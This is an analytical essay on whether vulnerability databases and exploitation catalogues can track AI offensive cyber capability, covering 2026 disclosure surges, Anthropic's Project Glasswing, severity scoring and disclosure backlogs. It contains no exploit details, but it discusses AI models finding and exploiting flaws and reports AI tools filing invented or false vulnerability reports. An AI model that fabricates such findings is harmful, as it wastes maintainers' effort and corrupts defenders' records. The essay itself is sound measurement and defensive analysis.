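# Tracking AI offensive cyber capability through vulnerability and exploitation data

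## What the public record of a vulnerability shows, and what an early warning would need

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security. Vendors, researchers and government agencies keep public records of known vulnerabilities. The records cover which products a flaw affects, who found it, whether working code to exploit it is in circulation, and whether attackers have used it. They are meant to help defenders decide what to fix first. AI models can now find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help. If AI is making attackers stronger, these records might also show a change before the damage becomes visible.

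Tracking AI offensive cyber capability through vulnerability and exploitation data has some merit. The data are free, dated and plentiful. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But whether faster discovery is good or bad news depends on whether defenders or attackers are doing it. Whether the data can show this depends on what a database entry records and which of several possible dates it carries.

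### The databases

The basic unit of the public record is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a standard record of one disclosed vulnerability with a public identifier such as CVE-2026-31431. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists software vendors, open-source projects, national response teams and bug bounty companies among the participants. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Huawei all issue identifiers for flaws in their own products, which gives vendors a large say in what enters the system. They can't veto an entry, however, because a researcher whose report a vendor ignores can still go to an independent issuer.

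The CVE List holds the authoritative vulnerability records. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) imports them and adds severity scores, weakness types and product data. *BOD 22-01*, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that the NVD covers all publicly known vulnerabilities that have a CVE identifier, whether or not anyone has exploited them. CISA and the security firm VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), and VulnCheck's is larger.

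Separate collections hold exploit code, meaning working demonstrations of how to use a vulnerability. Publishing such code is not itself an attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) combined four of these collections and found entries for 16,801 CVEs, roughly three times the 5,718 that the two KEV catalogues together list as exploited.

Another dataset, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), gives a daily estimate of the probability that a CVE will be exploited in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model produces the estimate, partly from threat reports, so a rising score is a prediction about attackers and should not go into a count of attacks.

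### From discovery to catalogue entry

A vulnerability can go through eight events on its way into these databases, though many never reach the later ones. Public datasets record dates for six of the eight events.

| Event | Where the public can see it | Date stored |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | Nowhere, as a rule | None |
| The finder reports it to the vendor | Nowhere, as a rule | None |
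| A CNA reserves an identifier | CVE List | Reservation date |
| The vendor prepares a fix | Vendor advisories, open-source code histories | Release of the fix |
| The CNA publishes the CVE record | CVE List, then NVD | Publication date |
| Someone publishes exploit code | Exploit collections | First public appearance |
| Someone observes exploitation | VulnCheck's KEV catalogue | First public report |
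| CISA lists the vulnerability | CISA's KEV catalogue | Date added |

**Discovery and report.** The finder may be an engineer at the vendor, an outside researcher, an AI system run by either, or an attacker. A flaw can exist for years before anyone finds it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that was 27 years old when the company's model found it. An outside researcher who wants a flaw fixed tells the vendor directly, or goes through a coordinator or a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. According to Mosk, researchers commonly give the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before they publish details. A CVE record can include a timeline of these events, but the CVE Program does not require one. An attacker who finds a flaw does not report it, so the public record begins only when someone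 else notices.

**Reservation.** A CNA typically reserves an identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. The reservation date is the earliest date the CVE List stores, but the CVE Program warns that it does not necessarily indicate when anyone discovered the flaw or told the vendor. The format has a separate field for the later date when a CNA assigns the identifier to a particular vulnerability. Mosk treats the gap between reservation and publication as a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. That is sound where the CNA already knew of the flaw when it reserved the identifier, but less so where it reserved identifiers in advance. Anyone using only the NVD cannot attempt this calculation for unpublished flaws, because the database leaves out reserved records, as NVD's *Vulnerability Status* notes.

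The CVE record has no dedicated field for the date of a fix, which appears instead in the vendor's advisory or the public history of the code. A CVE also doesn't prove that a fix exists, because the CVE Program tells CNAs to assign identifiers even when no fix is available. Some vendors release fixes on a regular schedule, monthly for Microsoft and quarterly for Oracle, so flaws discovered weeks apart can share a publication date.

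**Publication.** Under rules in force since 25 August 2026, a CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the vulnerability and must do so within 72. Another public reference must exist by the time the record appears. The official publication date can therefore be later than the actual disclosure, and the CVE Program uses the term "Reserved but Public" for identifiers that are cited publicly while their records are still blank. Even a delay of a few days matters, because an analyst who uses the record's date as the disclosure date will wrongly count attacks that came between the first public notice and the record as having happened before disclosure. The record has an optional field for the actual disclosure date, which CNAs fill in "if known". The year in the identifier is even less reliable, because a CNA may assign a number in one year and publish the record in the next.

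A published CVE record may also describe a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog traced 55 CVEs in the NVD to a single GitHub repository and found that 54 were invented by AI. A CNA can later reject a bad record, so a count taken today may shrink, though the identifier stays on the list, marked as rejected. NVD staff also leave some published records as "Not Scheduled", meaning they currently don't plan to add severity scores or product data, either because the flaw is out of scope or because other work comes first.

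Exploit code may appear before the CVE record, on the same day, years later or never. Its appearance makes an attack more likely, but CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* warns against treating it as a sign that an attack has happened or will happen.

Exploitation in the wild is the observed use of a vulnerability against systems without their owners' permission. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before or on the day of its public disclosure, and an N-day is one they exploit afterwards. "Zero-day" can also mean a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Anthropic used the term in this second sense when it announced in April that its model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, so it was not reporting thousands of attacks.

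CISA counts a vulnerability as exploited when there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. It also counts attempts that failed because the target was not vulnerable, and attacks on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders run to catch intruders. It does not count security research or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. VulnCheck's catalogue stores the date of the first public report of exploitation. Mosk, who uses both the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues, notes that these dates show when exploitation became publicly known, not when it began.

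CISA adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue when it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. An exploited flaw may therefore not be listed until a remedy exists. Each entry gives the date it was added and a due date for repair, but not the date of the first attack, as the columns in CVEDB's *KEV Analysis* show. CISA set up the catalogue in 2021 to tell federal agencies what to patch and by when, not to measure exploitation. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes a June directive that furthers that purpose by setting repair timelines according to risk.

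A Linux flaw known as Copy Fail shows how little the public record can contain about attacks. The flaw had been in the kernel, the core of the operating system, since 2017. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) gives 22 April 2026 as the publication date of its record, whose text already describes the fix. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 1 May, according to SC Media's *Copy Fail bug added to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities*, and by the time of that report reliable exploit code was public. The nine days between these dates don't measure the time to exploitation, because neither is the date of an attack. OffSeq's *Exploitation of ‘Copy Fail’ Linux Vulnerability Begins* reports that Microsoft had seen only limited exploitation, most of it connected with people testing the published code. The KEV entry would look the same if a criminal group had been using the flaw to break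 into companies for a month.

### Capability, use and detection

Much confusion about this data comes from failing to distinguish between what a model can do, what defenders do with it, what attackers do with it, and what observers detect.

Evaluators measure what a model can do on test exercises, but vulnerability databases don't include the results. A model can become much better at finding flaws while every public count stays flat, because few people have access to it or because the flaws it finds have not yet been fixed.

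Defenders' use of AI shows up mainly as disclosures, but the number of disclosures is only a rough measure of that use. Mosk points out that the count depends on discovery, validation, and a decision to publish. It doesn't show how many flaws remain undiscovered. More CVEs may mean that software is getting safer faster, that vendors have become more forthcoming, or that a backlog has cleared.

An early warning should catch attackers' use of AI, which may not track AI capability closely. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the economics of human labour and exploit development have limited cyberattacks. Attacks needed skilled people at many stages. Few people had the skills, well-paid software jobs competed for them, and the threat of arrest deterred some of the rest. Vulnerable targets, meanwhile, were plentiful. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government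 finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. On this view, a supply of new vulnerabilities would not by itself lead to many more attacks, because attackers already had more old ones than they could exploit.

Murphy and Stone then make two predictions about AI, the first of which would be easier to see in public data. They predict that attackers will develop exploits sooner, which should shorten the interval between disclosure and exploitation. The databases have dates for both events, though the dates are imperfect. They also predict that each attack will become cheaper, so that attackers turn to organisations they used to ignore. This could do enormous harm without showing up in the data. CISA's catalogue has one entry per vulnerability, so an attacker who uses a listed flaw against a thousand more companies adds nothing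 to it. Fraudulent emails that trick an employee into giving up a password don't appear there either, since no CVE is involved.

The number of known exploited vulnerabilities also depends on detection. A vulnerability enters a KEV catalogue only after someone monitoring an affected system recognises the exploitation and reports it. If security firms run more decoys next year, or use AI to read their logs, the number can rise even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Conversely, capable groups can keep the number down by avoiding detection. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) note in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* that the catalogue covers only publicly confirmed exploitation and so may miss targeted attacks, in which skilled attackers have the most reason to stay hidden.

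### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the thing it is meant to warn of, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. In an epidemic, the amount of virus in sewage rises before hospitals fill up, admissions rise as they fill, and registered deaths rise later. All three measures can be accurate, but only the sewage data comes early enough for a hospital to find more beds.

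Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. The KEV catalogue lags the exploitation of any single vulnerability because, as Shimizu and Hashimoto note, it documents exploitation only after it occurs. It could still give early warning of a broad wave of attacks if the first small cases are listed before the wave arrives. Disclosure counts come before any N-day attack on the flaws they describe, but they lag the discovery of those flaws by the time taken to fix them. With a 90-day repair period, a flaw that an AI system finds in January may not appear in the counts until April.

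An early warning needs a measure that changes before the harm occurs, and early enough for people to see the change in time. The measure also has to respond to attackers in particular, or there has to be a way to subtract the effects of defenders' work and better detection. Finally, it needs a long enough baseline, because disclosures come in monthly and quarterly batches that can look like a trend over a short comparison period. A measure can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. Time-to-exploit, the interval from disclosure to the first exploit or first exploitation, reflects attackers' behaviour more closely than a disclosure count does, but it depends on the least reliable dates in the record.

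### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Much of the evidence from 2026 depends on one AI model and how its developer released it. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model from Anthropic that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities far better than the company's earlier models. Anthropic did not train it to do this; the ability came with better reasoning about code. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, four large software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More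 than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received access. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme would extend to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

This staggered release lets researchers compare groups with and without access to the model. New capability usually reaches everybody at about the same time, but here a known set of large firms had the model from roughly a known date, while independent researchers did not. Anthropic's terms barred companies controlled from China or Russia throughout. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so effects may start in March.

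The divide is now less clear. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) records that in August Anthropic widened defenders' access to the cybersecurity capabilities of a later model, Mythos 5. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access to Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models. Security professionals who pass its checks get versions that refuse fewer requests, and Glasswing members are moving into one of the three levels.

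Other developers have been catching up. The rivals that Mosk considers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, all came out between spring and early summer and trailed Mythos Preview in tests at the time. But in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, a period that began in December 2026. Anthropic also did not name the organisations that joined in June, so a researcher studying disclosures from the second half of the year can no longer tell from public lists which vendors had the stronger tools.

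## How many vulnerabilities are disclosed, and what drives the number

CNAs published about four times as many CVEs in October 2026 as in October 2025. The monthly figures below come from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The dataset includes published records in the CVE List from every CNA and dates them by publication rather than discovery. No month before 2026 reached 5,500 CVEs, and every month from May to October 2026 set a new record.

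| Month | All CVEs, 2025 | All CVEs, 2026 | High or critical severity, 2026 | High or critical as share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 48% |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1,905 | 43% |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 2,926 | 49% |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | 2,561 | 45% |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 3,247 | 48% |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 4,125 | 53% |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 5,422 | 56% |
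| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 7,045 | 58% |
| September | 4,312 | 14,924 | 7,749 | 52% |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 8,491 | 50% |
| November (2026: to the 21st) | 3,009 | 12,087 | 5,986 | 50% |

The daily rate in November was slightly higher than in October, though those three weeks included a very large monthly release from Microsoft.

Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 100,928 CVEs by 21 November, and other running totals are close. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 by 9 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives 97,664 by 14 November from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which counted 48,150 in all of 2025. These trackers all count the same CVE records, so their agreement confirms little beyond the accuracy of the counting.

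Google Threat Intelligence Group's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, the last month in its series. Epoch AI counted 4,275 in January and 12,252 in August. Google's count is higher than Epoch AI's in January but lower in August, so a fixed difference in coverage can't explain the gap. Over those months, disclosures slightly more than doubled by Google's count and nearly tripled by Epoch AI's.

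Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organisations, to keep out noise from less reputable sources. Seventeen are large vendors such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and the other four are the open-source projects Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. In June their total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the Mythos Preview announcement. The June total for all CNAs was only 1.4 times the earlier record, set in March, but by October the monthly total had reached 2.9 times that record. At least seven of the 21 organisations were launch partners in Project Glasswing or belonged to one, so early access to the model may be part of the reason for their larger increase in June. But these organisations also have large security teams and a lot of code to search.

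In *The First CVE Wave* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Garrity broke the growth down by issuer and found in May that CVEs for Google's Chrome browser were up 563% for the year to date. VMware's were up 181%, Apache's 170% and Mozilla's 157%. CVEs issued by GitHub, which assigns identifiers for many open-source projects, were up 476%. Palo Alto Networks' were up only 37%, although its teams had spent over a month running several of the newest models on its products. Garrity could not tell then whether the surge would last, but monthly disclosures have since more than doubled.

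### Growth that needs no better AI

Disclosures were rising well before Mythos Preview. In Epoch AI's data, the total for 2024 is 40% higher than for 2023, partly because of an administrative change. The Linux kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied into older versions of the kernel. This sharply increased the number of CVEs without making the kernel less secure.

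Linux is an extreme case of a wider trend. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, attributes part of the growth to the CVE Program letting more organisations issue identifiers. The total rises when an organisation starts numbering bugs that it used to fix without numbering. Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities did not grow for this reason, so Zero Day Clock never divides one count by the other. This is sensible, because the share of CVEs that are exploited could fall simply because more organisations are filing records.

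Plugins for WordPress, the website software, inflate the total in a similar way. There are tens of thousands of them, many written by very small teams. Security firms such as Patchstack and Wordfence search them in bulk for vulnerabilities and also issue the CVE identifiers. The same coding mistake in 200 plugins can therefore produce 200 CVEs, some for products that hardly anyone runs.

Greater interest in finding bugs may also explain part of the 2026 jump, according to Epoch AI, which considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of it. In June, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, raised its forecast for the year. Its researchers attributed the increase to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a broad decline in software quality (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Vendors do much of the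 searching themselves. The Next Web reports that most of the vulnerabilities Google fixed in a recent Chrome update came from internal reports. If a vendor starts assigning identifiers to flaws that its staff used to fix without one, its count will rise even if they find no more flaws than before.

Release schedules bunch disclosures together. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in its October release and listed 1,094 CVEs in its November release (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). The November release came out on a single day and was equivalent to about 9% of all the CVEs published in the first three weeks of that month. Only one of the flaws in that release was under attack at the time. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that the number of bugs fixed in an update is a misleading measure because some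 bugs are much easier to exploit than others. Greig notes that a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of the year's disclosures.

Monthly disclosures varied sharply even before these large releases. They fell by 29% from October to November 2025, then rose by 81% in December, four months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. Using November 2025 as a baseline would therefore exaggerate any later increase.

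Some records should not count. CNAs reject CVEs that turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but they don't catch all of them quickly. JFrog, for example, found 54 invented flaws in the NVD. Duplicates should become more common as more teams run similar models over the same code. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had marked about 4% of the findings in its public ledger as duplicates by November. A duplicate that nobody spots before publication inflates the CVE count until a CNA rejects the record, so totals for recent months have had less time to shrink than totals for older ones.

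Most of these causes either act slowly or make the series fluctuate. They seem unlikely to have produced six record months in a row without AI also contributing, but together they could account for a good part of any one month's rise.

### What GitHub's figures rule out

The best evidence that the growth is broad comes from Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub. Garrity quotes Ficorilli as saying that no single reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume and no single project for more than about 7%. Ficorilli called the growth a "systemic shift" in how people report vulnerabilities.

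These figures show that GitHub's 476% increase did not come from one prolific researcher, one company submitting under its own name, or one badly written project that suddenly attracted attention. Since no reporter exceeded 3%, at least 34 must have been active, and the real number is presumably far larger.

They are weaker evidence about AI. Hundreds of reporters could be credited separately while all using the same model. They could also be using different models, older automated tools, or no such tools at all. Garrity thinks wider availability of capable models is the most likely explanation, which seems right given the timing, but the 3% figure would look the same if thousands of enthusiastic people had started searching open-source code by hand. The figure also covers only projects that get their identifiers from GitHub. Google's observation that a few vendors produced many of the year's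 disclosures is about the whole record, so both findings can be true.

Anthropic's discoveries are one possible concentrated cause, but their contribution looks small so far. Of the 93,450 CVEs published by 9 November, VulnCheck could attribute only 442, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. That count excludes any vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found with the model and published under their own names.

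### Bad reports

AI tools also produce reports of flaws that don't exist. VulnCheck takes vulnerability reports from outsiders, and Garrity says the many AI-assisted submissions were "slop" at first. Their quality improved noticeably over the following months, while the volume stayed high.

Maintainers read and reject most bad reports before they reach the CVE count, but this takes time. For example, Mythos Preview examined curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over networks, in the spring. Curl's code has been audited more heavily than almost any other. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the project's security team accepted one. The others were false positives or ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is not sceptical of AI tools in general, and notes that earlier ones had already led to hundreds of bug fixes.

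In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to open-source projects that opt in and leaves more of the checking to them. VulnCheck reports that by early November curl had decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had nine still to assess. About a quarter of the reports curl had assessed were therefore real vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's ledger gave a true positive rate of 94.2% at about the same time. VulnCheck treats the curl result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure. That doubt is reasonable, but curl is a single, unusually well-checked project and so a poor guide to the rest of open source, where easy flaws are more likely to remain.

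The load has led curl to change how it handles reports. According to Cornelißen, since 26 October the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public GitHub issues, keeping the private channel for high and critical ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg hopes that more people will help assess and fix flaws that everyone can see. Curl's disclosure data from before and after the change will not be directly comparable, because most flaws will now be public from the day they are reported, before a fix or a CVE exists. If other projects copy the policy, many of their minor flaws will also be disclosed before they are fixed, rather than after, as is usual.

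### Why filtering by severity doesn't solve the problem

One way to deal with trivial or doubtful records is to count only serious flaws. The usual filter is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 on factors such as the complexity of the attack and the privileges the attacker needs. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical, so a high-severity count excludes a flaw scored 6.9 even though it barely differs from one scored 7.0.

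Epoch AI uses the CNA's severity score where there is one, and otherwise a score added to the record by an authorised third party. The CNA is typically either the vendor, which has a reason to understate a flaw's severity, or a security research organisation, which may have a reason to overstate the severity of its own discovery. Three versions of the scoring system are in use, and Epoch AI uses the newest one available for each record.

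Many older records have no score of any kind, so a count of only severe flaws can rise just because more records are scored. In December 2023, 802 of the 2,658 CVEs in Epoch AI's data had no usable score. In January 2024, only six lacked one. Between the two months, the number of high and critical CVEs rose by 54%, from 784 to 1,207, while the total number of CVEs fell slightly.

Comparisons with the distant past are the least reliable. In early November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) endorsed a comment that 3% of all the critical flaws in recorded history had been found in the previous month. Epoch AI's records go back only to 2020, and October accounts for about 7% of all critical CVEs in them. But nearly two-thirds of the 2020 records have no severity score, so they don't show how many critical flaws there were that year. October was extraordinary by either measure, but the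 exact percentage means very little.

The NVD could in principle provide one consistent set of scores, since adding severity data is one of its main jobs, but it has not kept up with the number of submissions. Greig cites CISA figures showing that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A severity count based on the NVD's own scores omits every record that its staff have left as "Not Scheduled". That count can fall because staff had less time, and it will be least complete for software that the NVD treats as low priority.

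In August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, asked for public comment on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) gave the deadline as 13 October and invited experts to advise on using AI for the repair. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) responded with four structural changes meant to rebuild the whole CVE system. In September, CISA published its own framework for better CVE data, which *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a response to rising volumes. Any change in who scores which records will produce another jump like the one in January 2024.

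Google uses its own risk categories instead of CVSS's. Its analysts call a vulnerability high-risk if exploiting it would have a notable, direct effect on the target's security and would face no major obstacle. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that such disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but still made up only 3% of all disclosures. Google attributed the increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors concentrating their disclosures in particular release cycles. In August, Epoch AI classed 58% of CVEs as high or critical, about 20 times Google's share, though the two groups were looking at much the same flaws.

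The security firm Rapid7 also found that high-severity disclosures doubled year on year, from 4,268 to 8,539. Its vice president Christiaan Beek attributed the increase to automated tools and models such as Mythos. Cyber Daily quotes him warning that finding a candidate bug is not the same as turning it into a working exploit. Over the same period, the number of CVEs that Rapid7 confirmed as exploited fell slightly, to 40.

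### Search effort and capability

The number of flaws people disclose depends on how much they search and how many flaws they find per hour of searching. Better models raise the number found per hour, but more searching can produce the same increase in disclosures. Even a perfect count of real, serious flaws would combine both effects.

There is a good case that increased effort explains much of the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Mozilla's team said it had been working "around the clock" since February to find and fix flaws in Firefox with the newest models. Palo Alto Networks described a similar effort. Microsoft built its own AI discovery system, and Anthropic gave the Apache Software Foundation $1.5 million to help maintainers respond. After April, any security chief would have been expected to order a search of the company's code. Software contains many old flaws, and a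 determined search with the tools of 2024 would have found some of them too. On this view, the count reflects how much searching is being done, and it should fall once the backlog has been cleared.

People are arguably searching for vulnerabilities so much because AI has made searching easier. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a serious flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ messaging software, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human" and said it took a couple of basic prompts. A research agent from the firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software autonomously. If a search that once took a specialist several weeks now takes an afternoon, many more people will attempt it. The extra searching is then a result of better AI, so correcting the count for it would remove much of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

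If people were only searching harder with the same skill, the quality of their findings should fall as they use up the easy discoveries. Garrity instead saw submissions at VulnCheck improve while the volume held up. Google's analysts likewise found fewer low-risk flaws and more that let an attacker run code remotely. The share of high and critical CVEs in Epoch AI's data rose from 48% in January to 58% in August, which is also consistent with better tools. But by October the share was back to 50%, and the number of low-severity CVEs had more than quadrupled. The severity scores are unreliable, so this is modest evidence that capability improved, and it can't be used to estimate by how much.

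The reply explains why disclosures rose more persuasively than it justifies using them to measure attackers' strength. A cheap model that thousands of people run can produce more CVEs than a far better one that only one group can use. The work that became easier for Sunkavally also became easier for anyone with the same model and source code. Sunkavally reported the ActiveMQ flaw, so it entered the count, and attackers later exploited it. If an attacker had found it first with the same few prompts, the count would have been one lower.

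## What is found but not yet public

A disclosure count leaves out every flaw that someone has found but not published. Flaws that defenders find usually enter the count some months later, but those that attackers or intelligence agencies find may never enter it.

### Why disclosures trail discoveries

The usual 90-day window starts when the finder reports a flaw to the vendor, so it excludes the time the finder spends checking that the flaw is real. Checking takes up a larger share of the time before publication now that models can produce suspected flaws faster than people can examine them. After the report, the vendor works on a fix, and some vendors then wait for their next scheduled release. According to Mosk, the gap between CVE reservation and publication did not lengthen at Glasswing firms, but that gap covers only the later part of the time between discovery and publication.

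The backlog of undisclosed flaws can be large. According to Anthropic figures cited by Mosk, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed at the time. By comparison, Epoch AI counted 3,247 CVEs of that severity from all CNAs in May. The programme's terms may have further delayed disclosure. Quartz (2026) reports that findings had to stay inside the programme until May, when Anthropic began letting partners share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

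Both Anthropic and Google are now shortening the window. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Since 13 November the team has published details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich justifies the shorter limits by arguing that attackers with language models are now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Vendors asked for a gradual change because a sudden one would expose flaws before they had learned to fix them quickly.

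Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and longer ones in unusual cases.

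The new, shorter deadlines will temporarily raise the count even if nobody finds flaws faster. If Anthropic reported serious flaws at a steady rate, those reported in November and December 2026 would reach their 90-day deadlines in February and March 2027. Those reported in January and February 2027 would reach their 30-day deadlines in the same two months, so twice the usual number of deadlines would expire.

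Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the team to listing the vendor, product and report date of each flaw soon after reporting it. Outsiders can therefore count the team's reports months before they learn what the flaws are, but the counts cover only one team.

### From candidate to advisory

Anthropic (2026) publishes an unusually detailed account of its backlog on a disclosure dashboard, which counts the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models have found in open-source software. The count starts with candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these and write reports on the ones they confirm. The figures below are from 2 November 2026.

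| Stage | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
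| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |
| Advisories (230 CVEs, 503 GitHub advisories) | 733 | Not a share of flaws |

Nearly two-thirds of the reports bypassed the outside firms, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, so the rows are not successive stages of one process. Dividing all 5,087 reports by the 6,009 confirmed flaws gives 85%, but this is not a reporting rate because it mixes two groups. Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers through the review process. Some of the rest are duplicates that do not need reporting, but Anthropic says it is holding back many real ones for lack of capacity.

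The later rows overlap too. The patched total includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report, so it is not a subset of the acknowledged total. There are more advisories than patches because a flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and an advisory can come out before the fix. In the published lists, one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings, one of which has two CVE numbers of its own.

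The reviewed findings are unlikely to be typical of all the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look critical or high-severity. Applying the 94.2% confirmation rate to every candidate, which would give nearly 36,000 real flaws, is therefore unreliable. The rate also counts duplicates of known bugs, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. A maintainer may reject findings that an outside firm would confirm, which explains part of the gap between Anthropic's rate and curl's much lower one.

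At least 28,365 candidates had neither come through a firm's review nor been sent to a maintainer. The backlog is growing. Between late August and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 11,813 and the number of patched flaws by 208. The share of candidates that had been patched rose only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

Very little of what is found reaches a CVE count. Anthropic's searches had produced one CVE for every 165 candidates, and fewer than half of those CVEs appeared in the dashboard's public list. Some fixes will never appear in a CVE count, because maintainers shipped them without an advisory.

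### What outsiders can check

Alongside the totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry begins as a hash, a fixed-length string computed from a document by a standard formula, SHA-3-512. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the document from the string. Anthropic can therefore publish the hash of a flaw's description without helping an attacker.

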